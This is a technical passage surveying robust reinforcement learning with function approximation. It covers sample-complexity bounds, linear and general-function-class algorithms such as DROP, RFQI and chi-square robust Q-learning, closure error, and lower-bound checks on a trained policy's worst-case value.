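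In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) gave examples of learning from a fixed data set in which the basis represents the optimal action values exactly and the coverage coefficient stays below a constant. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For ten trillion states the cube root is only about 22,000, but for a continuous state space no finite number of samples is enough. This is because almost every state in the data appears only once, so the learner cannot connect the transitions into a state with the transitions out of it.

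The closure error can be large even with exact representation and good coverage, and the examples of Foster and colleagues rely on this. The positive results below all assume, in some form, that the robust update stays in or near the function class.

### Planning with a known model, and lower bounds for robust learning

These results limit learning from samples. A planner with the full model of the tree can look up which final state gives the reward, although it may have to check a billion of them. Petrik and Subramanian's aggregation bounds and Petrik's DRADP bounds, described earlier, assume a known model, so they are consistent with the lower bounds.

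Few lower bounds are known for robust problems specifically. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) leaves open the question of a lower bound for its setting. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) compares its results with known lower bounds for tabular and linear models, but lists none for general function classes.

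When values are stored in a table, the lower bound they quote for total variation sets suggests that robustness can make learning easier. In these sets, the opponent can move up to a fraction R of the probability from some next states to others. The bound contains the factor min{H, 1/R}, which is 10 for H = 100 and R = 0.1. An opponent this strong can end most episodes early, so rewards far in the future matter less.

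But Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the number of samples can become exponential if the opponent can reach states that the nominal model does not. In a variant of the slipping robot example, the robot reaches one rare state only after twelve slips in a row, each with probability 0.1. Every other state is worth 100. In the rare state, one action leads to a value of 100 and another to −100. A learner training on the nominal model needs about a trillion attempts to see this state once. With R = 0.1, the opponent can send the robot there directly. If the policy has the wrong action in that state, the worst-case expected value of the next state drops from 100 to 80.

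The nominal return hardly depends on that action, so the ordinary problem is easy and the robust one is practically impossible to learn by interaction. The robust problem is just as hard with a table of values as with a fitted function. A simulator that can start in any chosen state avoids this difficulty if the user knows which states to choose.

### Taking the worst case factor by factor

A robust linear MDP makes the closure error zero by assumption. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, use features φ₁, …, φ_k of state-action pairs and assume that the nominal transition probabilities have the form

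p(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_k(s, a) μ_k(s′)

Each factor μᵢ is a fixed probability distribution over next states. The features are nonnegative and must sum to 1 so that the next-state probabilities also sum to 1. Drawing the next state is therefore equivalent to picking factor i with probability φᵢ(s, a) and then sampling from μᵢ. The reward is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ₁, …, θ_k.

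The opponent changes the factors instead of the transitions. It may replace each μᵢ independently with any distribution within total variation distance R of μᵢ. Uncertainty sets built this way are called d-rectangular, after d, the number of features.

For any value function V, let mᵢ be the lowest expected value of V that the opponent can achieve with factor i. Then

min over all factors of Σ φᵢ(s, a) E_{μᵢ}[V] = Σ φᵢ(s, a) mᵢ

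because a sum with nonnegative weights is smallest when every term is as small as possible. The same k worst-case distributions are therefore the worst at every state and action. Adding the reward gives the robust update

(TV)(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) (θᵢ + γmᵢ)

which is a weighted sum of the original features.

The argument would fail with negative features. The opponent would maximize the expected value under factor i wherever φᵢ is negative and minimize it wherever φᵢ is positive. The update would then have a kink where the feature changes sign, and no single weight could reproduce it.

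The update already lies in the basis, so the projection does not change it. The fitted value at any state and action is an average of the k weights, so the sup-norm argument for Gordon's averagers applies. Repeated updates therefore converge for every discount factor below 1, even without the transition-dominance condition.

Samples from the nominal model are enough to estimate the mᵢ, because the opponent's problem for a total variation set has the equivalent form

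mᵢ = max over α of { E_{μᵢ}[min(V, α)] − R(α − min V) }

with the expectation under the nominal factor and α ranging over the possible values of V. For example, if a factor leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to the worst state, worth −100, with probability 0.1, then α = 100 gives 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 60. This is the value after the opponent moves a tenth of the probability from the good state to the bad one. In practice, the learner cuts off the values of observed next states at α and regresses them on the features, which estimates the expectations for all k factors at once.

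### Sample bounds for linear models

Wang and colleagues turn this into an offline algorithm called DROP. It works backwards from the last of H steps. At each step it estimates the weights by regression, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for features the data determine poorly.

The penalty protects against overestimated values. If it exceeds the regression error everywhere, the fitted values at each step lie at or below the robust update of the next step's values under the chosen policy. They then pass Iyengar's test for a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, so the algorithm returns that bound along with the policy. The linear model makes this possible because a bound on the error in k weights also bounds the error at every state, including states that never appear in the data.

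With N recorded trajectories and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss, averaged over starting states, is with high probability at most

96 √( C k² H⁴ log(3HN/δ) / N )

where δ sets the probability of failure. The coefficient C compares the data with the visits of the optimal robust policy under every model in the set. It does this feature by feature instead of state by state, and other policies do not matter. This is a worst-case performance bound for a fitted value function, at any horizon. Wang and colleagues report that it needs fewer samples than the best earlier result by a factor of at least k.

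With 66 features, 100 steps and the smallest possible coefficient, C = 1, guaranteeing with 95% confidence a loss below 10 out of a maximum return of 100 still takes nearly two quadrillion trajectories. Without the constant and the logarithm, it takes about 4 billion. A second version of the algorithm weights the regression by estimated variances and has a tighter bound, but its theorem requires √k ≥ H, or at least 10,000 features for 100 steps.

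The theorem also has a condition that reintroduces a dependence on the number of states. The number of trajectories, N, must exceed a constant times log(HN/δ) divided by the smallest positive probability that any state-action pair occurs in the data at a given step. If the data are spread over ten trillion pairs, that probability is at most one in ten trillion, so the condition requires more than ten trillion trajectories. For continuous states, there may be no smallest positive probability.

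*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear model to learners that collect their own data. Its objective penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy. The best policy then multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of its scaled action value and renormalises. This keeps the policy random and avoids a search for the single best action, which is hard when there are many actions.

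Gu and colleagues bound the average loss over N episodes by order k²H²/(α√N), ignoring logarithms. They measure this loss on the objective that includes the penalty, so it is not quite a loss in worst-case return. The constant α measures how thoroughly every policy explores every direction of the feature space at every step. From a fixed starting state, a policy can meet this requirement at the first step only if it randomises over at least k actions. Gu and colleagues note that α is at most of order 1/k. Substituting 1/k for α in their theorem gives k³H²/√N, but they summarise the result as k²H²/√N.

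Their main simulation has five states, four features and three steps, and the best first action in the test environment is the opposite of the best one in training. The new method performed better than three non-robust methods, especially under large shifts, and about as well as an existing robust method that picks the action it estimates to be best. The environment satisfies the linear model by construction, so the test does not show how the method performs when the model is only approximately right.

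### What the linear model excludes

Few practical systems have this form with a small number of features. In a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair has one possible next state, so every factor the pair uses must put all its probability on that state. Pairs with different next states therefore cannot share a factor. The number of features must then be at least the number of states the system can enter, which for the ten-quantity problem could be ten trillion. Random noise in the transitions relaxes this requirement, but there is no reason to expect a small basis, such as the 66 quadratic functions, to meet even the relaxed requirement.

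The uncertainty set is also restrictive, because it lets the opponent change the factors but not the proportions in which they are used. Suppose one factor leads to a state worth 100 and another to a state worth −100, the lowest value, and a machine at one location uses them in proportions 0.9 and 0.1. Its nominal expected value is 80. With R = 0.1, the opponent can lower the value from the first factor to 80, which gives a worst case of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. If wear at this location changes the proportions to 0.5 and 0.5, the expected value falls to 0, well below 62.

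To cover the worn machine, the designer has to raise R to about 0.44. But the opponent can then use the larger R against every action that relies on the first factor. A reliable machine elsewhere that uses only this factor drops from a nominal value of 100 to a worst case of 11. The set cannot represent one location deteriorating while the rest stay the same, unless that location has its own features. A designer who picks the set because it suits the features may therefore end up with one that is both too small and too pessimistic for the changes that occur in deployment.

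Hu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs*, also object that d-rectangular sets keep the features fixed, and want the opponent to change the features and the factors together. Solving this exactly requires a separate nonconvex problem for every state and action, so they relax it. At each step, their opponent chooses one shift of the average feature vector and one shift of the weights, both of limited length, to lower the policy's average value as much as possible.

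The relaxed opponent may produce transition values outside the range 0 to 1, so they aren't valid probabilities, as in the earlier method of Roy and colleagues. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a player who guesses every bit of a string correctly earns 1 in each remaining step. With 50 guesses, 100 steps and an uncertainty of 0.02 per transition, the exact worst-case return is about 18. The relaxed value is −24.5, although the game has no negative rewards.

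The relaxed value can also be too optimistic, because the opponent targets an average over states. In a one-step problem, suppose a policy spends 99% of its time in a state with features (1, 0) and 1% in a state with features (0, 1), and the opponent may shift the reward weights by a vector of length 0.5. The shift that most reduces the average lowers the common state's value by almost 0.5 but the rare state's by only 0.005, while a shift aimed at the rare state could lower its value by 0.5. The relaxed value therefore exceeds the exact robust value at the rare state, which contradicts the paper's theorem that it never does so at any state.

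Their guarantee compares policies by the relaxed values and contains a term that more iterations do not reduce. At every step, this term is at least twice the allowed length of the weight shift. When that length is above 0.5, the term exceeds the largest possible reward per step, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their simulations use lengths up to 1.2.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti and colleagues do not assume a linear transition model. Their method, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), learns from a fixed data set and works with general function classes, including those built from a fixed basis. Its total variation uncertainty sets are rectangular in the usual sense, with a separate worst case for each state and action.

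RFQI assumes a fail state, such as a robot lying on the ground and unable to get up, where the system stays forever and earns nothing. Since all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can be worth less. The worst-case expected value of the next state is then the maximum over α of E[min(V, α)] − Rα, where the expectation is taken under the nominal model. The best cut-off α can differ for every state and action, so each round of RFQI first fits a second function g(s, a) for the cut-off, then uses it to update the value function.

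1. Fit the cut-off function *g* by maximizing the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − R·g(s, a) over the data.
2. Fit the new action values by least squares to the targets r + γ[min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − R·g(s, a)].

A single optimisation over functions thus replaces a separate search for every state and action.

The guarantee needs a small closure error, a class of cut-off functions that contains nearly optimal ones, and coverage. Unlike the coverage coefficient in the previous section, this one ranges over all policies but only over the nominal model. This is enough because the opponent does the most harm by moving probability from the best outcomes to the fail state, which makes no other state more likely than under the nominal model. The value at the fail state is known, so there is no error there.

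The same observation removes the difficulty with transition dominance. As long as the fitted values are nonnegative, the opponent has a worst-case choice that raises only the probability of the fail state. Tamar and colleagues' condition exempts transitions into terminal states, so their contraction proof works with β = γ at every discount factor for a fixed policy and data generated by that policy.

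The assumption also makes the robust problem very pessimistic over long horizons. With R = 0.1, the opponent can add 0.1 to the probability of failure at every step. At γ = 0.99, no policy's worst-case return can then exceed 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2, while the highest possible nominal return is 100.

Let *e* be the root-mean-square closure error over the data and N the number of recorded transitions. If the cut-off class is rich enough, then after K rounds the worst-case loss, averaged over starting states, is with high probability at most

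γ^K/(1−γ)² + √(6C)·e/(1−γ)² + 16/(R(1−γ)³) · √(18CL/N)

where √C is the largest ratio of a policy's nominal visits to the data, and L is a logarithm that grows with the size of the two function classes. Only the first and last terms shrink with more computation and data.

At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the middle term is about 24,500 times *e*, so it exceeds the largest possible worst-case return of 9.2 when *e* is above 0.0004. With R = 0.1 and L as small as 10, the last term falls below 9.2 only after about 55 quadrillion transitions. The proof uses a horizon of 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, but the opponent's failures shorten the effective horizon to about 9, so a sharper analysis could probably reduce these figures considerably. As it stands, the theorem shows that the loss can be made small but gives no usable numerical bound for a long-horizon problem.

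Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On CartPole they changed the force that pushes the cart and added random actions. Under these changes RFQI earned more reward than two non-robust methods and about as much as a "soft-robust" method that trains on data from several models. On Hopper they changed the stiffness of the leg joint, and RFQI's average reward fell more slowly than the other methods' did. The results are averages over 20 training runs and, as in earlier experiments, do not measure worst-case values.

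### Learning online with a general function class

Ghosh and colleagues remove the need for a data set with known coverage by letting the learner explore the nominal environment. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, keeps a set of candidate value functions whose robust update errors are small on the data collected so far. In each episode, it selects the candidate with the highest predicted return, follows that candidate's greedy policy and adds the new transitions to the data. If the prediction was too high, the new data should expose an error, and the algorithm then removes the candidate.

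The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D, limits how long this can go on. Roughly, it counts how many policies in a row can each visit states that reveal an update error not revealed by any earlier visits. In a robust linear MDP with *k* features, D is about *k*. The theory also requires robust completeness, which means that the robust update of every function in the class stays in the class, so the closure error must be exactly zero.

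For a total variation set with fail states, the number of steps needed for a loss below ε is of order

H⁵ · min{H, 1/R}² · D · L / ε²

where L is again a logarithm of the size of the function classes. With H = 100, R = 0.1, D = 66, L = 10 and ε = 1, this is about 660 trillion steps, without the constant. The number of states does not appear.

Ghosh and colleagues state similar bounds for chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets, which limit how strongly the opponent may reweight the nominal outcomes. These bounds are less secure because the proof adds up update errors along the learner's visits in the nominal model, while the loss occurs under the worst-case model. With a fail state and a total variation set, nominal visits are enough, as for RFQI. But a chi-square or KL opponent can make rare states much more frequent, as with the robot that fails after six slips. The proof then needs a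 limit on the ratio of worst-case to nominal visit frequencies, and the paper assumes none. The KL bound has a further problem. It is proportional to the square of the set's radius, so it falls to zero as the set shrinks, even though a set of radius zero is an ordinary MDP, which a learner cannot solve without samples.

In the experiments, a neural-network version of the algorithm was trained on standard CartPole and then tested with random actions, weaker pushes and poles of different lengths. It did better than three non-robust methods in all three tests. With changed pole lengths, for example, its score stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best alternative scored between about 330 and 480. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the radius was the best of several tried.

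The robust update probably does not account for these gains. The neural version explores with random actions instead of the optimistic candidate set, and its published pseudocode does not fit the cut-off function as the theory requires. It trains the function to push a correction term towards zero, up to a slack β, and adds that term to the ordinary target value. With β = 0, the setting that worked best against random actions, successful training would reduce the correction to zero, leaving ordinary Q-learning.

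## Convergence at every discount factor and the error that remains, 2023–2026

The linear models of the previous section make the closure error zero by assumption. With an ordinary basis and uncertainty set, the projected robust Bellman operator still need not be a contraction. Since 2025 there has been a method with a proven error bound at every discount factor below 1. But the bound includes the closure error, and at long horizons it multiplies that error by so much that even with a very good basis, the bound on the policy's loss can be as wide as the whole range of values.

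### Uncertainty sets designed for sampling

An actor-critic method adjusts a policy, the actor, using a fitted value function, the critic. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the critic robust in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. This is usually difficult because one sampled next state is not enough to determine the opponent's best response. According to *Finite-Time Bounds for Distributionally Robust TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Srikant and Murthy, 2025), Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing the uncertainty set so that samples give an unbiased estimate of the robust update.

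One of their two sets uses double sampling. The simulator returns two next states for the same state and action, and the opponent may put up to ½ + δ of the weight on the one with the lower value. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 100 and −100, where the bad one has a probability of 0.1, the two samples differ in 18% of cases. The opponent has a choice only in those cases, so it can raise the probability of the bad outcome to at most 0.1 + 0.18δ, which is 0.19 at the largest possible δ of ½. It cannot add an outcome that the simulator never produces.

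The other set measures distance through the features. It uses an integral probability metric, which *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) defines as the largest difference between E_p[f] and E_q[f] over all functions *f* in a chosen class. Take the class to be the weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most 1. If V has weights *w*, every distribution *q* within distance δ of *p* then satisfies

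E_q[V] ≥ E_p[V] − δ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ leaves out the weight of the constant feature, because a constant has the same average under both distributions. The learner therefore needs only an ordinary sample and a penalty on the size of the weights. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) lists this among several ways to evaluate a policy robustly. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* carries the penalty over to neural networks by applying it to every parameter except the bias in the last layer.

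A set defined this way depends on the basis. In the earlier crash example, the ordinary state and the crash share one feature, so the distance between any two distributions over them is zero, and even a set of radius zero contains a model in which the crash is certain. The risky action's worst-case value over that set is −98, but the penalty is zero and the fitted estimate stays at 1.

The critic also still needs a small set to converge. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that, in both designs, the projected update contracts only if the set's diameter is of order 1−γ. With double sampling, each sample has a weight of at most ½ + δ instead of ½, so no transition can become more than 1 + 2δ times as likely. Transition dominance then requires γ(1 + 2δ) < 1, so at γ = 0.99, δ must be below about 0.005. In the example, a δ of 0.005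 raises the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 10.09%.

A similar calculation for the weight penalty gives the condition γ(1 + δ/√μ) < 1, where μ is the smallest mean square over the data that a weighted sum of the features can have when its weight vector has length 1. If every state's feature vector has length at most 1, μ is at most one over the number of features. With 66 features and γ = 0.99, δ must then be below about 0.0012 to meet the condition.

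Li and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues with showing that transition dominance can fail for standard divergence-based sets whatever the discount factor γ. For example, a chi-square set of radius 0.1 lets an outcome with a nominal probability of one in a million become about 317 times as likely. Transition dominance then holds only for γ below about 1/317, and this limit approaches zero as the outcome gets rarer.

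### Freezing the target

Mandal and colleagues do not require the projected operator to contract, and in some problems it does not contract in any norm. An update that contracts in some norm has exactly one fixed point, as Chen and Maguluri (2026) recall in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. But in the two-state divergence example, the projected robust equation has two solutions when every reward is +1 and none when every reward is −1.

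Their algorithm instead works in rounds.

1. Save a copy of the current action values, called the target.
2. Fit new weights to the robust update of the target, leaving the target unchanged.
3. Clip the new function to the range from −1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ) and make it the next target.

In the second step, the values to fit no longer depend on the weights the algorithm is learning, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem with one solution. Small corrections after each observed transition converge to that solution. Deep reinforcement learning already used frozen "target networks" in this way to stabilise training.

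To see how the error develops, let Q̂ be the current target and Q̂′ the next one, and suppose that Q̂′ differs from the exact robust update TQ̂ by at most *e* at every state and action. Since Q⋆ = TQ⋆,

‖Q̂′ − Q⋆‖ ≤ ‖Q̂′ − TQ̂‖ + ‖TQ̂ − TQ⋆‖ ≤ e + γ‖Q̂ − Q⋆‖

Only the exact operator has to contract here, and it does so in the sup norm at every discount factor. The projection adds an error of at most *e* per round. After many rounds, the effect of the starting point disappears and the remaining error is at most *e*/(1−γ).

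With perfect data, each round is the same as a round of fitted robust value iteration, except for the clipping. Freezing the target therefore does not guarantee that the fitted functions converge, but the inequality limits how far from Q⋆ they can end up. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) used a related argument for ordinary MDPs.

### From evaluating a policy to choosing one

The October 2025 version of the work concerns the value of a fixed policy under total variation and Wasserstein sets, which limit how far the opponent can move probability between states. Mandal and colleagues proved that the number of transitions needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. They treated the search for a good policy in a short supplementary argument.

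The revision, retitled *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, makes that search the main result and bounds the worst-case loss of the greedy policy. It also switches to chi-square sets, for which the worst-case expected value of the next state is

max over η of { η − c · √( E[(η − V(s′))₊²] ) }, with c = √(1+δ)

The expectation is under the nominal model, and (x)₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example with values of 100 and −100 and a radius of 0.1, the best η is about 270 and the formula gives 61.

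The square root makes this hard to learn from single samples. One sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average square, but its root is a biased estimate of the root of that average. At η = 270, averaging the roots of individual samples would give about 71 instead of 61, which would understate the opponent's effect by half.

Mandal and colleagues remove the root with a standard inequality. For every positive *u*, √z ≤ ½(z/u + u), with equality when u = √z. The worst-case expected value is therefore also

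max over η and u of { η − (c/2) · ( E[(η − V(s′))₊²]/u + u ) }

The average is no longer under a root, so one sampled transition gives an unbiased direction for adjusting η and *u*. A poor choice of either can only make the estimate too low, which is cautious, but the least-squares fit that follows can still raise some values.

The best η and *u* differ between states and actions, so the algorithm fits both using their own features. It also keeps *u* above a small floor ℓ to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. In each round, it reads new transitions in two stages from one continuing trajectory.

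1. Use N transitions to adjust η and *u* for the frozen target, then average their parameters over the stage.
2. Use K further transitions to fit the action values to the reward plus γ times the estimated worst case.

### The bound term by term

After T rounds, the expected value of the largest error is at most

γ^T ‖Q̂₀ − Q⋆‖ + 1/(1−γ) · { S_K + (γ/μ)·[ S_N + E_η + (c/2)(E_u + E_u²/ℓ) + cℓ/2 ] + E_Q }

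where Q̂₀ is the first target and μ has the same meaning as before, now for features of state-action pairs.

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| γ^T ‖Q̂₀ − Q⋆‖ | starting values | more rounds |
| S_K | sampling noise in the fitted action values | more transitions in the second stage |
| S_N | sampling noise in η and *u* | more transitions in the first stage |
| E_η | features that cannot represent the best η | better features for η |
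| E_u | features that cannot represent the best *u* | better features for *u* |
| cℓ/2 | the floor under *u* | a lower floor, which increases S_K, S_N and E_u²/ℓ |
| E_Q | closure error | a basis closer to closed under the robust update |

Coverage enters through μ, which Mandal and colleagues assume is positive. They also assume that the data-collecting policy keeps visiting every state and action. With 66 features, the factor 1/μ is at least 66. With a separate table entry for each state-action pair, it is at least one divided by the smallest share of visits to any pair, so for ten trillion pairs it is at least ten trillion.

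If the features are good enough for an error of ε, the total number of transitions needed grows as ε^−6, again ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. This rate comes from the first stage, where the corrections grow as 1/ℓ² and the floor ℓ has to shrink in proportion to ε. The noise in the corrections after N transitions is then about 1/(ε²√N), which has to stay below ε. In the second stage, the number of transitions needed grows only as ε^−4.

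The constants are also very large. For 66 features, γ = 0.99 and an error just below 1, the theorem requires more than 10³⁴ transitions per round, even with favourable values for everything else. That many transitions are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments use far fewer. For the same error, the combined contribution of the feature errors and the floor inside the braces must be below 0.0025.

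### Why the closure error matters most

More data and more rounds can remove the sampling terms, and better features for η and *u* can reduce the others. With the basis for the action values fixed, the closure error E_Q remains. It can leave an error of E_Q/(1−γ) in the action values, and the greedy-policy bound multiplies this by 2/(1−γ). The policy's worst-case loss is then at most

2E_Q/(1−γ)²

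With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a closure error of 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200. Values range from −100 to 100, so the loss can never exceed 200 and the bound adds no information. In general, the bound is informative only if the closure error is below 1−γ.

| Discount factor | Width of the range of values | Closure error at which the bound becomes uninformative | As a share of the width |
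|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.005% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.00005% |

Such small errors are hard to achieve with a smooth basis. The value function has a kink where the best action changes, and if the system is nearly deterministic, the robust update carries the kink back to the states that lead there. The best quadratic approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 is x² + 1/8, which is off by 1/8 at several points. A kink of the form 0.08|x| therefore produces an error of about 0.01, although its height is only 0.04% of the range at γ = 0.99.

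The closure error also depends on where the data come from, because it measures the error of the least-squares fit, not the best available fit. In the earlier projection example with feature values of 1 and 10, the least-squares fit to a constant of 1 was wrong by about 4.5 at the rarely visited state. A smaller weight would give values of 0.18 and 1.8, reducing the largest error to 0.82. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change the least-squares fit.

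### The two-state example under the new bound

The new theorem also covers the two-state divergence example with zero rewards. With a chi-square radius of 1, the opponent can choose either next state, and every weight of −100 or below gives clipped values of −100 in both states. At γ = 0.99, one robust update turns these into −99. The least-squares fit is then −59.4 in the first state and −118.8 in the second, which clipping raises to −100. The error of 39.6 in the first state is the closure error of the basis.

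The theorem's error bound is therefore 39.6/0.01 = 3,960, on a scale from −100 to 100. From a starting weight of −1, the clipped loop reaches the values −59.4 and −100 after 24 rounds and stays there. Clipping makes this convergence possible, but the values are wrong by up to 100.

A run can succeed even when the closure error is large. Without an opponent, the example has the same closure error of 39.6, but the loop converges to zero from every starting weight. Closure error is the largest error over all functions in the class, including those that never occur in a particular run.

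The proof needs the errors only for the targets that occur. If the example with the free opponent starts from a positive weight, the update error shrinks to zero with the weight, and the same argument proves convergence to the correct values. If it starts from a negative weight, the error grows to 39.6. A user who measured the update error in each round could therefore get a much better bound, but would have to find the largest error over all states and actions.

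### A cliff and a pendulum

Mandal and colleagues tested the chi-square algorithm in two experiments. The first, MiniCliff, is a small grid in which the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. In the nominal model, the agent moves in a direction other than the one commanded with probability 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, the opponent can raise this probability to about 0.195. The algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a separate table entry for each state and action.

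The grid is small enough to compute the optimal robust values almost exactly and measure the largest error in the learned values. This error fell as data accumulated, up to six million transitions, and ended lower with floors of 0.1 and 0.3 than with a floor of 1. The learned policy avoided the cliff. It did worse than an ordinary policy near the nominal failure rate but stayed closer to the optimal robust policy at higher rates.

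This tests robust values more directly than the earlier experiments did. But MiniCliff uses a table, which has no closure error, so it tests the sampling and floor terms without testing the term that matters most for a fixed basis.

The second experiment uses a continuous task in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright. In training, the motor reverses a nonzero command with probability 0.1, and the chi-square set of radius 0.25 allows this probability to rise to 0.25. The action values come from a neural network. All methods continued from the same 150,000 steps of ordinary training, and the comparison used ten runs with 100 test episodes each.

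With few or no reversals, the robust and ordinary policies performed similarly. At a reversal probability of 0.25, the two robust versions earned about 129 and 125 more points of total reward, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 95 to 164 and 86 to 165. Mandal and colleagues state that the theory does not cover this experiment. The network's features change during training, and the method reuses old transitions, whereas the theorem requires fixed features and a finite number of states. The test also varies a single reversal probability and does not search the whole uncertainty set for the worst model.

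### Continuous states and an explicit opponent

For continuous states, Li and colleagues avoid the projected robust operator. They describe the uncertainty with a finite list of simulators, such as one each for low, normal and peak demand in a warehouse. Their version of rectangularity lets the opponent choose how to mix the simulators separately in each state, but the mix must be the same for all actions in that state.

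Such a set can be easier to specify than a ball around one nominal model. Li and colleagues point out that the same change in the rate of a Poisson demand process can produce very different Kullback–Leibler divergences. Raising the average demand from 0.1 to 1.1 orders per day gives a divergence of about 1.6, while raising it from 100 to 101 gives about 0.005. A designer who knows only how far the rate might shift can list the relevant rates but cannot easily choose one radius that suits every case.

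To evaluate a fixed policy, the method keeps an explicit opponent and improves it in rounds.

1. Simulate the policy against the current opponent, and use temporal-difference learning to fit Q(s, a, k), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* when simulator *k* produces the next state.
2. Average these values over the policy's actions to find how much each simulator would hurt the policy in each state.
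3. Shift the opponent's proportions towards the simulators with the lowest accumulated values.

After the last round, the method returns a weighted average of the fitted values. It can compute the opponent's proportions from the saved fits whenever the simulation reaches a state, so it does not store them for every state.

In each round, the policy and the opponent are both fixed, so the data come from the same process that the fit evaluates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a contraction at every discount factor in this setting. The opponent minimises between fits rather than during them. The method needs to sample from every simulator on the list, whereas Mandal and colleagues' algorithm uses one trajectory from the nominal model.

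Li and colleagues state that, with high probability, the estimated worst-case values are within ε of the true ones at every state, with a number of samples of order 1/ε² up to logarithms. However, ε cannot be smaller than

8ε_approx/(1−γ)

where ε_approx is the largest error of the temporal-difference solution at any state, action and simulator, over all policies and all opponents. More samples do not reduce it. The basis has to suit every opponent that might arise, and a large error in a single rarely visited state counts in full.

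If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as assumed, values at γ = 0.99 lie between 0 and 100. An estimate of 50 everywhere is then never wrong by more than 50. The guarantee improves on this only if ε_approx is below 1/16, or about 0.06% of the range. A second approximation arises when the designer draws K sample values to represent a continuous physical parameter such as wind speed. The error from this shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

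The two-state example shows how ε_approx differs from the closure error. When all rewards are zero, temporal-difference learning finds the true values exactly against every opponent, so ε_approx is zero and the method gives the right answer even against an opponent who can choose any next state. With a reward of +1, the temporal-difference solution against an opponent who chooses both states equally often has values of about 5.5 and 11 instead of 100, so ε_approx is at least 94 and the guarantee is vacuous.

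The proof also has a gap that matters for a worst-case claim, because it bounds the accumulated sampling error at one fixed state while the theorem covers all states together. An argument that covers all feature vectors at once could probably close the gap, but it would require more samples as the number of features grows. Li and colleagues use the evaluation inside approximate policy iteration to choose a policy, and report a sample requirement of the same order.

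Letting the basis grow with the data can also reduce the approximation error. In *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), the critic is a neural network whose size increases with the number of samples *n*, and its squared approximation error falls as n^(−2/(d+2)), where *d* is the dimension of the problem. The result assumes that robust updates produce functions without abrupt jumps. In ten dimensions, halving the unsquared error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

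## Checking a policy after training, 2015–2026

A bound derived from a training method has to cover every value function that could arise during training. After training, there is only one policy to assess, and a separate check can give a lower bound on its worst-case return. This check works the same way whether the training algorithm converges or diverges.

### A floor from one update

Let π be the finished policy, T_π its robust Bellman update and *v* any function of the state, such as the fitted value function. Suppose one update lowers *v* by at most ε at every state, so that T_πv ≥ v − ε. The policy's worst-case value then satisfies, at every state,

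V^π ≥ v − ε/(1−γ)

To prove this, let c = ε/(1−γ) and L = v − c. Subtracting a constant c from a function lowers its expected value by c under every model, so T_πL = T_πv − γc. Since T_πv ≥ v − ε by assumption and ε + γc = c, we have T_πL ≥ v − c = L, so L passes Iyengar's test for a lower bound on V^π. No smaller constant works in general, because if every reward is −ε and v is zero, the true value is exactly −ε/(1−γ).

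With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is v − 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the previous section, a closure error of the same size gave an uninformative loss bound of 200. The floor is tighter because ε applies to one function instead of the whole class, and counts only the states where the update lowers that function's value. The policy is also already fixed, which removes the factor of 2/(1−γ) for errors in choosing actions.

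The trained value function is often a poor choice of *v*. In the two-state divergence example with a reward of +1 at every step, one solution of the projected equation has values of about 5.5 and 11. The update lowers the second value by about 1.8, which puts the floor about 183 below the fit, worse than the trivial floor of −100. The same one-feature basis also contains the function with values 1.94 and 3.88, which the update doesn't lower at all, so these values are a valid floor, though a weak one because the true value is 100. Adding a constant to the basis would make the floor exact.

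A designer can search directly for the combination of basis functions that gives the best lower bound on the policy's value. This search is a linear program, as DRADP is for a fixed policy, because the condition v ≤ T_πv is a set of inequalities linear in the weights, one for each state and each distribution in that state's uncertainty set.

### Floors and distance from the optimum

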